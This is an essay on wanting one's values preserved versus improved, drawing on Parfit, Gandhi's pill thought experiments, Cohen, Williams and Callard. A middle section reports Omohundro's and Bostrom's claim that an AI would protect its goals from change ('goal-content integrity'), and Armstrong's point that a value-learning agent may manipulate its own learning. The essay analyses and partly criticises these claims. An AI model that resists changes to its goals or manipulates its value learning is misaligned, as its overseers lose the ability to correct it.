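# Wanting One's Values Preserved and Wanting Them Improved

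## What it means for values to change, and why the two wishes conflict

People's values change over a lifetime. Many people want to keep caring about what they care about now, so that they never become someone who would betray it, but they also want to come to care about better things, or about the same things more wisely. Philosophers have discussed both wishes, mostly in writing about personal identity, rational choice and moral progress. Artificial intelligence researchers have a more practical reason to discuss them, since a machine that serves a person's values has to respond in some way when those values change.

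In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man asking as a corrupted successor. In middle age he does ask her to consent. Parfit thinks she could plausibly believe that her husband has no power to release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man.

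The nobleman is afraid that he will stop himself and feel fine about it, not that somebody else will stop him. As a middle-aged landowner, he will not experience the end of his socialism as a loss and will probably think that he grew up.

But if every departure from the nobleman's present ideals counted as corruption, he would have to guard against good changes as well. As a boy he presumably took his future estate for granted, until something such as a book, a famine or a talk with a tenant changed his mind. If he had signed the same kind of document then, he would never have had the chance to sign this one as a young socialist. He also could never come to care about something he now overlooks, such as the position of his wife, whose consent he is using to bind himself.

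Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the older man also has a complaint. On Parfit's account, as Beck reads it, only the self who received a promise can waive it, and no self can bind another by promising. The young nobleman's scheme relies on the first rule but breaks the second, because he signs away an inheritance that will belong to a later self who never agreed. Beck adds that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects, and that the wife made her promise to her husband, not only to the socialist in him. This last point seems persuasive, because talk of a new self makes the change sound total when only part of what the man cares about has changed.

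### Values, ends and means

A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake and uses to judge outcomes, actions or people. The nobleman's concern for the peasants is one. An *object-level preference* is about the world or one's own conduct, such as his preference that the peasants own the land. A *meta-preference* is about which preferences or values to have, or how they should change. His wish to remain a socialist is a meta-preference, and so is a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes.

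The American philosopher Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, traces such attitudes to people's ability to step back and observe their own minds. They can approve or disapprove of what they find, and so can want to stay as they are or to change; both wishes come from the same ability. Frankfurt also uses this ability to separate what people care about from desires they merely have. He imagines a father with a sudden impulse to kill the son he loves. Because the father does not accept the desire as his own, Frankfurt holds that it gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one that better reasons outweigh. A desire by itself gives a person no reason, he writes: "What it gives him is a problem." (Other philosophers hold that every desire supplies at least some reason.) On Frankfurt's view, then, if the nobleman feels a pang of longing for a house in Petersburg,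 his values change only when he accepts that longing as his own.

People want some things as ends, for their own sake, and other things as means, because they expect them to lead to something else. They can give up a means without changing any of their ends. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff (2022) describe someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well stop using the toothpaste, but she can still care about her teeth as much as before. The same is true of political programmes. Suppose the nobleman learns that peasants who received small plots in another province soon had to sell them to moneylenders. He may give up on plots and set up a cooperative instead, but he still wants the peasants to live decently.

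A rough test is to imagine that the new information turns out to be false. If the story about the moneylenders were false, the nobleman would return to his plots, but the correction would make no difference to the middle-aged landowner.

Information can also change ends, which makes the test harder to apply. If the nobleman hears that peasants have burned down a neighbour's house, he might lower his estimate of what a gift of land would achieve, which is a change of means. Or the news might embitter him, so that he no longer cares how the peasants live. The news would then have changed his ends, even though, judged by his earlier ends, it gave him no reason to change them.

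The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that changes in prices, incomes and information can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing without any change in people's underlying tastes. If that held everywhere, the two wishes could hardly conflict, because every apparent change of values would just be someone finding a better or worse way to get what they had always wanted. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff give several reasons for thinking that preferences do change. Appetites vary with hormones and blood sugar. Adults remember childhood pleasures that no longer please them, and it would be strange to attribute all of that to new beliefs about the activities. It is also hard to make sense of people refining their tastes, or curbing an appetite before it grows, unless tastes and appetites can change.

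### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, sorts changes in values into three kinds. In *replacement*, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same question. Ammann's example is Anna, who used to eat meat, changes her view of whether animals count morally, and becomes a vegetarian. In *development*, a person takes on a new value without giving any up. Bob still values courage and comes to value compassion as well. In *refinement*, a person forms a more detailed version of a value they already hold. Clara at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later decides that it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

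Anna's diet alone would not show which kind of change she had undergone, or whether her values had changed at all, since she might have stopped eating meat on her doctor's advice. According to Ammann, a real change in values has to make a substantial difference to how the person reasons and behaves, and it has to be one that could have gone another way. Somebody who obeys at gunpoint behaves differently without valuing anything new. And if Clara could only ever have arrived at one idea of honesty, a sceptic might say that she had held it in a latent form all along.

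Ammann answers that sceptic with the example of a child who finds all violence atrocious. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, but may equally come to think that the state must keep a monopoly on force to hold violence down. The early feeling is compatible with both views, so later experience must help determine which one the child adopts. Ammann also argues more generally that human minds are limited and people keep encountering things they have never considered. Nobody starts out with an attitude to all of these things, and forming an attitude to something wholly new is already a change in values.

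One could reply that only shallow values change, and that these serve deeper values that stay fixed. Ammann considers a man called Garry who learns to love poetry. Perhaps Garry always wanted pleasure and has discovered that poems supply it, much as a person who wants chocolates loses interest in a yellow box on finding it empty. If the reply means only that some values are more stable than others, Ammann agrees. The stronger version, which is close to Stigler and Becker's position, holds that everything people take up is a means to some fixed end. This is difficult to refute because one can always name an end general enough to cover the case. It also explains less than it seems to. A nobleman who once took pleasure in justice and now takes it in rents may have wanted pleasure all along, but his values have changed in any sense that matters to the peasants.

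The nobleman fears replacement. The other two kinds of change are often harmless, but the earlier self can still lose something. If Bob adds compassion to his courage, he will sometimes hold back where he once would have charged, so courage influences his actions less even though he still values it. Clara might have refined her honesty differently, for instance by working out which white lies are acceptable, and her younger self could have seen that as a betrayal.

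### Where the two wishes part

The wish to keep one's present values as they are is a *conservative meta-preference*, and the wish for them to change for the better is a *progressive meta-preference*. These terms are unrelated to party politics. The young nobleman, for example, is a socialist with a strongly conservative meta-preference.

A person can often have both wishes without noticing any conflict. When the nobleman learns about the moneylenders and changes his plan, he corrects a factual error, which serves the values he already has. Losing an impulse one never endorsed is similar. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) mentions people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. For them, losing the instinct is an improvement and also protects the values they would want to keep.

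The two wishes conflict when the ends themselves change and the earlier and later selves disagree about the result. *Prospective endorsement* is approval of a change by the self who has not yet changed, and *retrospective endorsement* is approval by the self who has. If the younger Clara would have welcomed her wider idea of honesty, her change has both. When a man slides into an addiction he dreaded and hates being addicted, his change has neither. The nobleman's change has only retrospective endorsement, because the young man would reject it and the older man is content with it. Each judges the change by the values he has at the time.

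The nobleman needs a standard for what counts as better, so telling him to accept a change if it is for the better does not help much. If he judges by his present values, he will accept new means and perhaps some refinements, but he will reject any change that goes against those values, including the changes he most needs. If he judges by the values he would have afterward, he will approve of almost any change, just as a thoroughly indoctrinated member of a sect approves of his indoctrination.

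The same difficulty reveals a gap in the ordinary account of rational choice. *Choosing for changing selves*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, starts with the decision whether to take an umbrella on a walk, which depends on how likely rain is and how much one values staying dry and having one's hands free. But a person deciding whether to become a parent may expect the decision to change what they value, and it is then unclear whether they should decide by their current values or the ones they will have later.

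Some invented numbers show how much can hang on this. Suppose that the outcome a man's values favour is worth 10 to him and the other outcome is worth 0, and that the nobleman puts the chance of losing his ideals at 0.6. Suppose also that the document, once he has signed it, really does hold. By the values he has on the day he signs:

- signing is worth 10, because the peasants get the land whatever becomes of him;
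- not signing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, because they get it only if he stays a socialist.

By whatever values he turns out to have when he inherits:

- signing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, because he will probably wish he had kept the land;
- not signing is worth 10, because he will do as he likes with it.

The ranking reverses even though both calculations use the same probabilities, and learning more about the peasants would not make the two answers agree.

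Parfit also noticed that someone who can already see that a future value would be better justified than their current one has, in effect, already changed their mind. So a person can look forward to growing wiser in general, but cannot yet see the point of the specific changes that would be new to them. The progressive wish therefore means, to some extent, agreeing to changes one cannot yet evaluate, and a careful person will want to set conditions. The wish then becomes a *conditional meta-preference*, a wish to change, or not to change, one's values only if some stated condition holds. The nobleman could have told his wife to consent if good arguments had persuaded him, and to refuse if he had merely grown fond of the income. She would then have had to distinguish *moral growth*, a change in values that is an improvement, from *value drift*, a change that comes about without good reasons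 and that the earlier self would not endorse. Philosophers dispute what makes a change an improvement, and therefore where legitimate influence on a person's values ends.

The wife can leave the matter open until her husband asks, and then argue with him. The designers of a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what a person values and acts on the result, have to decide more in advance. If such a system ran the nobleman's estate, they would have to settle beforehand how it should respond when his instructions change. A system that always carries out the latest instruction gives the older man his way without anyone having argued for it. The systems also have a version of the problem themselves. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an agent that acts on its current values while learning its future ones can have a motive to manipulate the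 learning. One proposal is *extrapolation*, which means working out what a person would value after more information, thought or experience. Coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known scheme of this type, would do this for humanity as a whole. Philosophers had a similar idea in "ideally considered" preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with all the relevant facts and no mistakes in reasoning. But Franklin and colleagues observe that these conditions are meta-preferences too. Someone who believes that their true preferences emerge in moments of strong feeling could reasonably reject the calm mood, and a designer who builds it in has overruled them before the extrapolation starts.

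## Reasons for wanting one's values kept as they are

There are serious arguments for refusing to let one's values change, though someone who refuses may only be stubborn. Two of the best-known arguments come from stories about Gandhi and a pill.

### Gandhi's pill

In the simpler story, as Scott Alexander tells it in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses, and he would refuse even for a million dollars. As a pacifist he does not want people to die, and he knows that they would die if he took the pill. He might be quite content afterwards, but that gives him no reason to accept now. His reasoning runs like this:

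1. Gandhi judges the pill by the ends he has when he makes the choice.
2. If he takes it, his later self will have different ends.
3. A later self with different ends will serve his present ends worse than one who still shares them.
4. So his present ends give him a reason to refuse.

Parfit's nobleman reasoned the same way when he signed his document. This reasoning doesn't depend on the merits of pacifism, so a contented murderer could use it to refuse a pill that would make him gentle.

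Because the steps are so general, AI researchers have applied them to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro listed protecting its own goals among the "drives" he expected an advanced AI system to have. By "drive" he meant a tendency, not a feeling (see *Instrumental succession*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this drive "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to work for its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom limits this to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its subgoals as it learns. He also thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or switch bodies may have little use for any particular body, but it still needs something to work towards its goals in the future.

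*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the stronger claim that an agent that cares only about maximising a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) will never take an action that it can foresee will alter that function. This claim is too strong, because other agents may react to what an agent wants. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself value honouring contracts so that others will deal with it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine devoted to making paperclips that comes under the control of a more powerful machine, which orders it to care about ecosystems instead. Giving in might then be the paperclip maker's best option even by its own standards. Bostrom adds that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, as people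 often do. For example, it may want to become the kind of agent that is moved by compassion.

The third step is also weaker for people than it looks. It holds for Gandhi because he would do the killing himself. Someone who wants a distant war to end loses little by that standard if they stop wanting it, because they probably can't affect whether it ends. People also have many goals at once, and a means that serves one goal may not serve the whole set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this criticism of a parallel argument about self-preservation. It argues that nobody can predict that an agent will pursue such a means without knowing what the agent's goals are and how much each one weighs. A pacifist who also wants to feed the hungry might rationally give up a little pacifism if doing so would feed enough people.

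### Whether reason forbids dropping an end

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to Omohundro and Bostrom's reasoning itself. They argue that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take any means required by a goal they have. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want a conclusion that holds for agents with almost any ends.

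On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, a discussion of the paper includes an example about cake. Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she thinks it over and abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. A commenter asks Southan how she can avoid violating her goal on Monday night. He replies that eating cake stops being her goal once she abandons it, so she never fails at a goal she still has. He adds that cake is not the best case for the argument.

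A critic in the same discussion answers with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and is passing up something she needs to get one.

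Southan and his co-authors anticipated this reply. They agree that people should not normally leave themselves without means they will need later, but they make an exception where the means is the goal itself, because people then fail to achieve the goal only after they no longer have it. The critic responds that neglecting the means is what makes them irrational, whether or not anyone still cares about the failure.

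Part of the disagreement is about how to state the rule. On the wide-scope reading, it is irrational to combine intending an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out, which are intending the means, dropping the end, or dropping the belief. Critics of this reading complain that it treats all three alike, although dropping the belief seems less rational than the others. If dropping the end is a legitimate way out, Ronya doesn't break the rule, since her decision and the loss of her goal are the same event. But Marian still wants the blue wall for the rest of the first day and does nothing to preserve that want, which looks like the forbidden combination. Gandhi's case resembles hers, because he is still a pacifist when he reaches for the pill.

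Other commenters put the disagreement into symbols. Write *s*ₜ for the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ for the values an agent starts with and Vₜ for the values it has at time *t*. An agent could try to maximise either of two sums:

- Σ V₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every future state by the starting values;
- Σ Vₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each state by the values the agent has by then.

The first kind of agent protects its values. The second would do best to adopt values that are very easy to satisfy, which few people would recognise as what they want from life. Southan says that the paper assumes neither sum. He also grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that a superintelligence might keep its goals for reasons other than means-end rationality.

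Even if logic does not forbid Gandhi to stop being a pacifist, he still has a reason to remain one. He cares about the people he would kill, and they would be just as dead if he no longer minded. Most people also care about things beyond themselves. A commenter on another LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism*, points out that nobody would accept a thousand dollars one year before their death if it meant their family would be tortured one minute after it. If people can care about what happens after they die, they can also care about what happens after their values change.

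### Attachment to what one already has

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something better could replace them. Suppose that a sculptor could make a somewhat better statue, but only by destroying a fine one. Cohen assumes that the fine statue is valuable in itself, and claims that valuing it properly means valuing that particular statue, not just the amount of beauty in it. A person who would happily make the swap doesn't value the statue in this way. So there is a reason to keep it, although a large enough improvement could outweigh that reason.

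Cohen gives two further reasons. The first is that people value some things, such as a house they grew up in, because of their own relation to them. The second is that people should accept some things as given, because not everything exists for us to reshape to our aims.

Nebel (2022), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues that the first ground is incomplete, because caring about objects instead of amounts of value does not by itself favour the objects that already exist. Someone could own one of Princess Diana's dresses, value it for its connection with her, and lose it while acquiring another of hers that is equally precious. The owner can care about dresses for their own sake and still not much mind the exchange. Cohen's rule also protects too much, since it would give people a reason to keep a pleasant sensation going when a slightly better one was available. Sass (2021), in *Value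 Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds that someone who cares only about producing the most value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting an object's history as part of its value.

Samuel Scheffler tries to fill the gap by starting from the person who values something. On his account, as Nebel presents it, valuing something involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a statue that does not exist yet. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) develops this approach. Breaking an attachment hurts, and people who are always ready to leave what they have for something better, in marriage for instance, may live worse than those who are content.

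Nicholas Agar makes a similar argument about a person's whole outlook, rather than about statues, colleges or spouses. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the conservative bias*, reports that Agar opposes certain radical enhancements of the mind and body because they would change what people care about and so cut them off from what they value now. Agar would oppose them even if the enhanced people gained objectively better things to value. Davies notes the parallel with Cohen but doubts that cognitive enhancement or longer lives would change people's outlooks as severely as Agar predicts.

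Even where the change would be severe, the argument may not carry over. A father who is attached to his daughter has a reason to protect her. He also has a reason to protect his love for her, but part of that reason is that she will fare worse if he stops loving her, which is just the means-end argument again. Cohen's argument adds something new only if the love is itself valuable, and worth keeping even if the father would come to care for someone else just as well. That seems right about love, but much less plausible about a grudge or a preference for one political party.

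Quigley's appeal to pain applies poorly when the attachment itself is lost. The owner of a broken vase grieves because she is still attached to it, but someone whose attachment has faded often feels nothing, as with Parfit's landowner, who in middle age does not mourn his former socialism.

Cohen's principle also gives no reason to reverse a loss. Nebel imagines that Cohen's college, All Souls in Oxford, turns itself into a Christian rock record label, among other changes, and then has the chance to go back. The principle gives a reason to keep the college as it now is, provided it still has some value. Quigley notes that Cohen admitted this sort of result and thought it a shortcoming. The problem is more serious for values, because the day after losing his old outlook, the landowner could cite the same principle in favour of his new one, so long as there was some good in it. A person who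 wants protection against drift needs a reason to prefer the original values, and a bias towards whatever exists does not give one.

### Most changes are losses

People's values are detailed, and the details depend on one another. A good doctor cares about her patients' comfort, about telling them the truth and about getting their consent. If she lost only her concern for consent, she might become a dangerous doctor rather than just a somewhat worse one, sedating patients for their own good without asking them. Many changes to her values would make them worse, and comparatively few would be improvements by her current standards. So if a change is made without regard to whether it is an improvement, she should expect it to make her values worse.

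An invented example shows how the odds work. Say that one possible change in twenty is an improvement by her present standards and worth 5 to her, while each of the others costs her 1. A change picked at random is then worth 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.7. (She can only count something as an improvement because her values include ideas about how to become better, like Bostrom's agent that wants to be compassionate. If all she cared about were fixed outcomes, every change of ends would look like a loss or at best a matter of indifference.)

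One objection is that human values do not change at random. People read, argue, make friends unlike themselves and regret things they have done. In the discussion of *Value Deathism*, one commenter says that their ancestors disapproved of lending money at interest but would probably have changed their minds if they had seen how well loans work in a modern economy. Changes that come from this kind of experience are improvements much more often than random changes are, and the process does not have to be very reliable. With the numbers above, it is worth having if more than one change in six is an improvement, because at exactly one in six the expected gain and the expected loss are both 5/6. If half the changes are improvements, each change is worth 2 on average.

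But a change in values can be far from random and still not tend to improve them. Income, fatigue and the wish to fit in also influence people's values, and they tend to push the same way for years, as when a landowner lives off rents for thirty years. Random shifts partly cancel out. Someone who takes a hundred steps, each in a random direction along a line, typically ends up about ten steps from where they started, while someone steadily pushed in one direction ends up a hundred steps away. So the argument supports being choosy about what one lets change one's values, but gives little support to refusing all change. It is strongest against changes whose causes have nothing to do with whether the new values are any good.

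### A million dollars for a small change

In Alexander's second story, a weaker pill reduces Gandhi's reluctance to murder by only 1%. It comes with a million dollars, which he could give to charity, perhaps saving lives. Gandhi accepts, because a man with 99% of his reluctance still won't kill anybody. He then gets the same offer again.

Alexander supposes that Gandhi would at first be willing to let the pills reduce his pacifism to 95%, but no further. But the Gandhi who decides whether to take the sixth pill is already at 95%, and he cares a little less about pacifism than he did at first. If each Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, the 95% Gandhi will go on to 90%, the 90% Gandhi to 85%, and so on until he is killing everyone he meets in Delhi.

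Some made-up figures illustrate the trap. Suppose the good done by each million dollars counts as 1. A fall of *d* percentage points, measured from Gandhi's position when he judges it, counts as a loss of *d*²/10, so small falls matter little and large ones matter a great deal. Taking *d* pills is then worth *d* − *d*²/10 to him, which is highest at five pills.

| Pills taken | Reluctance left | Worth of the whole deal to the original Gandhi | Worth of the last five pills to the Gandhi who chose them |
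|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 0 | +2.5 |
| 20 | 80% | −20 | +2.5 |
| 50 | 50% | −200 | +2.5 |
| 100 | 0% | −900 | +2.5 |

The original Gandhi would rather stop at five pills, because five are worth 2.5 to him and six are worth 2.4. The 95% Gandhi measures the loss from 95%, so the sixth pill is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to him, and he takes it. Nobody tricks him at any stage, and he makes no mistake in arithmetic.

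If the original Gandhi foresees this and has no way to stop himself later, he should not take even the first pill, since his real choice is between 0 and −900. He would then be turning down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone would notice, which Alexander finds odd. Alexander proposes a *Schelling fence*, a stopping point a person fixes in advance and treats as special, even though a nearby point might have done as well. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, or he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth.

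With the figures above, the 95% Gandhi has to value those possessions at more than 2.5, the most he thinks he could gain by going on. He also has to keep caring about them. A threat to burn his essays on non-violence, for example, would lose its force as the pills took effect.

The fence can sometimes hold without the friend. Alexander gives the example of a man playing a computer game late at night who has work in the morning. If he asks himself at midnight whether to play for ten more minutes, he will say yes, and again at 12:10. But if he decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as stopping now or probably playing until dawn, and he may well go to bed. The 95% Gandhi can reason in the same way. If breaking the fence means sliding all the way down, the remaining 95 pills are worth 95 − 902.5 = −807.5 by his own standards. He will be tempted to put up a new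 fence at 90%, but if he has just broken one fence, he has reason to expect that he would break the next.

The weak point in the story is the assumption that Gandhi's tolerance for change shifts with his values. A person might keep judging each change against their original values, out of loyalty to a principle or because old friends remind them how they used to talk. Many slippery slopes also stop partway. Alexander observes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without public alarm, and suggests that tradition may have made that exception a new fence. Fences can also block good changes. A man who enjoys cockfights may come by small steps to care about animals, a change he would have refused at the start, and it would be a pity if a fence around his original tastes had prevented it.

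### Letting values drift

Some people think there is little need to guard against changes in values. Nesov quotes two of them in *Value Deathism*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel observes that human values have always evolved and expects them to keep evolving alongside new technology. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it acceptable, "if not ideal", for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

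Nesov compares this attitude to the way people who believe they cannot avoid death persuade themselves that it is not so bad. He argues that whether people can prevent a loss and whether it is a loss are separate questions. He also denies that it matters how slowly values change. People notice when values change overnight but treat the same change over two centuries as normal, although the world ends up in the same place. The example of Gandhi taking a hundred small pills supports this.

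One commenter accepts that value drift is bad, "literally speaking", but says their present values already include wanting later decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like. This seems a better defence than Hanson's, because it gives a reason to welcome some changes but not all. Bostrom similarly writes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they do not know exactly what their values are and want to be able to correct their beliefs about them. Someone who discovers that she never really cared about prestige, for example, has corrected such a belief without betraying her values.

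Some of the disagreement about value drift comes from the term itself. LessWrong's *Value drift* page defines it broadly enough to include personal growth, and nobody wants to prevent all of that. If drift means only change that happens without good reasons and that the earlier self would reject, its defenders have to make a stronger claim. Some do, arguing that because circumstances gave people their present values, clinging to those values when circumstances change is mere attachment. But circumstances gave people every value they have, including any fondness for letting go, so this argument cannot show which values to give up. If a woman learns that she hates cruelty only because of how her parents raised her, cruelty is still as bad as she thought.

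A more modest defence of value drift appeals to freedom. Members of a charitable movement sometimes worry that their colleagues will grow less altruistic with age, and look for incentives to keep them committed. They would be appalled if a racist organisation did the same to keep members who were having doubts. This is a good reason to be wary of binding other people's values. It has less force against Gandhi, who binds only himself when he hands his possessions to his friend, although by the sixth pill he may feel that the promise was made by someone else.

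## Reasons for wanting one's values revised

The case for revision begins with evidence that people make moral mistakes, some of them terrible, without noticing. Someone who protects all his values from change also protects any mistaken ones.

### Past moral mistakes

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious, happens on a large scale and involves many members of a society. One of his two arguments runs roughly like this:

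1. Almost every past society committed such wrongs, for example by oppressing women, torturing prisoners or exploiting foreigners.
2. Many of the people responsible sincerely believed that they were acting well.
3. So people can be confident in their values and still be badly wrong.
4. Nothing marks out the present generation as the exception.
5. So it probably has serious moral blind spots as well.

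Williams defends the fourth step against the objection that people today have given up so many old cruelties. The Romans congratulated themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. That was real progress, but they failed to see how wrong it was to go on crucifying people and keeping slaves. Williams adds that a generation is unlikely to have all the right values unless its parents already came close, and his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

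Williams's other argument does not rely on history. Suppose a person is 95% sure of each of fifteen independent claims, such as that eating meat is not a catastrophe and that prisons are not one. The chance that all fifteen are true is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so at least one is probably false. Williams thinks these figures are generous, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, the chance of having made one would be 15 × 0.05 = 75%. But errors can also go together. Someone who derives all fifteen claims from one moral theory may be right about everything if the theory is right, and in the extreme case the chance of any error falls to 5%. The exact figure therefore means little, though getting it as low as 5% requires unusual faith in one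 theory.

Williams writes for fellow *moral realists*, who hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. According to Nicholas Sturgeon, only a realist can really believe that any of their moral views might be mistaken. That seems too strong, because someone who thinks morality depends on people's attitudes can still discover that their own values conflict or that some of them depend on a false belief.

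None of this is a reason to change one's values at random. Williams says that until people recognise what they are doing wrong, a change is as likely to make things worse as better. He recommends looking for the mistakes and staying able to correct them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 but the states never ratified. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked later amendments on the subject. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong.

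The nobleman's document is a similar device that serves a better cause. Williams prefers laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. The nobleman could hardly accept such an arrangement, because the middle-aged landowner he is afraid of becoming would decide whether to renew.

John Stuart Mill gave a related argument for leaving opinions open to challenge. In the excerpt from *On Liberty* (1859) in *Why should we listen to, and encourage, dissent?*, he argues that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty. He says everyone admits to being fallible in theory, but few allow for it in practice. He also observes that the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking.

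In *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, Macleod reads Mill's case for free speech as an appeal to the value of truth, with separate arguments for opinions that are true, false and partly true. Later readers have extended Mill's case from opinions to whole plans of life. On this view, a person should act on the best values they have now but keep the freedom to change their mind.

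### Values that evolution shaped

Mill's Londoner owes his religion to his birthplace. Natural selection may likewise have given people some of their values regardless of whether those values are right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the argument with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The trees may still be native to Australia, but you no longer have a good reason to think so.

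The premises of the evolutionary version are that natural selection strongly influenced some human values and that it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were morally true. If that is why people care more about their own group than about strangers, the strength of the feeling is no evidence that strangers matter less.

This fits with the earlier point that cruelty is no less bad if a woman hates it only because of her upbringing. The pill does not make the belief about baobabs false either. But the woman still needs a reason to trust her hatred of cruelty that does not come from her upbringing, and she might point to what cruelty does to its victims.

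A thorough sceptic will answer that evolution also explains why she cares about victims. Joyce and Sharon Street have made such arguments about moral values in general. These arguments are of little use to someone who wants better values, because they cast the same doubt on any standard that person might use to correct the old ones. Narrower arguments are more helpful. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare, so a person could use that concern to correct their egoism. But even narrow arguments can be extended to other values. Dale and Saad worry that an AI system that learned to reject favouritism towards humans, on the ground that it grew out of tribal loyalty, might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

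Street's own conclusion was that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. Dale and Saad think that evolution could still have led people to mistaken moral beliefs, though on Street's view this may seem as impossible as debunking the rules of etiquette. Suppose that moral truth is whatever people would settle on if they started from their present attitudes and reflected with full information. A man who believes that wasting food is always wrong might give up the belief once he knew how he came to have it. His present belief would then be mistaken, even though his own attitudes set the standard.

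### The music student

People sometimes want new values without thinking anything is wrong with their old ones. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and does not care whether he comes to like music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would turn down any way of getting it that did not help her appreciate music. She still has to promise herself chocolates to sit through a symphony, and she cannot yet say to her own satisfaction what she expects to get from the class.

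Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this sort of effort *aspiration*. Her argument that it is rational, and that it needs its own explanation, goes as follows:

1. Jane is working to change herself, so she must be acting on some reason.
2. She is trying to value music for its own sake, which she does not yet do, or hardly does.
3. The things she already values cannot fully explain this. If she were after only the grade and the chocolates, she would behave like Brad.
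4. A full love of music cannot explain it either, because someone who had that would not need the class.
5. So she must be acting on a reason that reaches beyond what she values now.

Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*, meaning anticipatory. In the interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything (Ep. 38)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), she says that it has two faces. The near face consists of things the student can already grasp, such as that people she admires are taking the class. The far face is the value of music itself, which the student can name but not say much about. Callard also writes in *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) that the student knows her appreciation is defective and feels a need to improve it.

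Ordinary means-end reasoning gives Jane two answers, as it did the nobleman. The class may be a poor use of her time by her present ends but an excellent one by the ends she will have if it works. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit concluded that in big decisions of this kind, such as whether to have a child, it is arbitrary to favour either set of ends. L. A. Paul suggested that the choice could still be rational for someone with a general preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that such a preference would be an equally good reason to have a child or to emigrate, so it would not explain why Jane chose music.

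Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new kind of reason. He once hated running but liked being outdoors, clearing his head and meeting a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, he noticed more things to enjoy, and he eventually loved it for itself. His reasons changed, but he had enough ordinary reasons to run at every stage. He also points out that people rarely understand their goals completely. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects similarly. Callard grants that an aspiring person partly grasps the new value, and Wolfson thinks this partial grasp and the desire it arouses are enough to explain what the person does.

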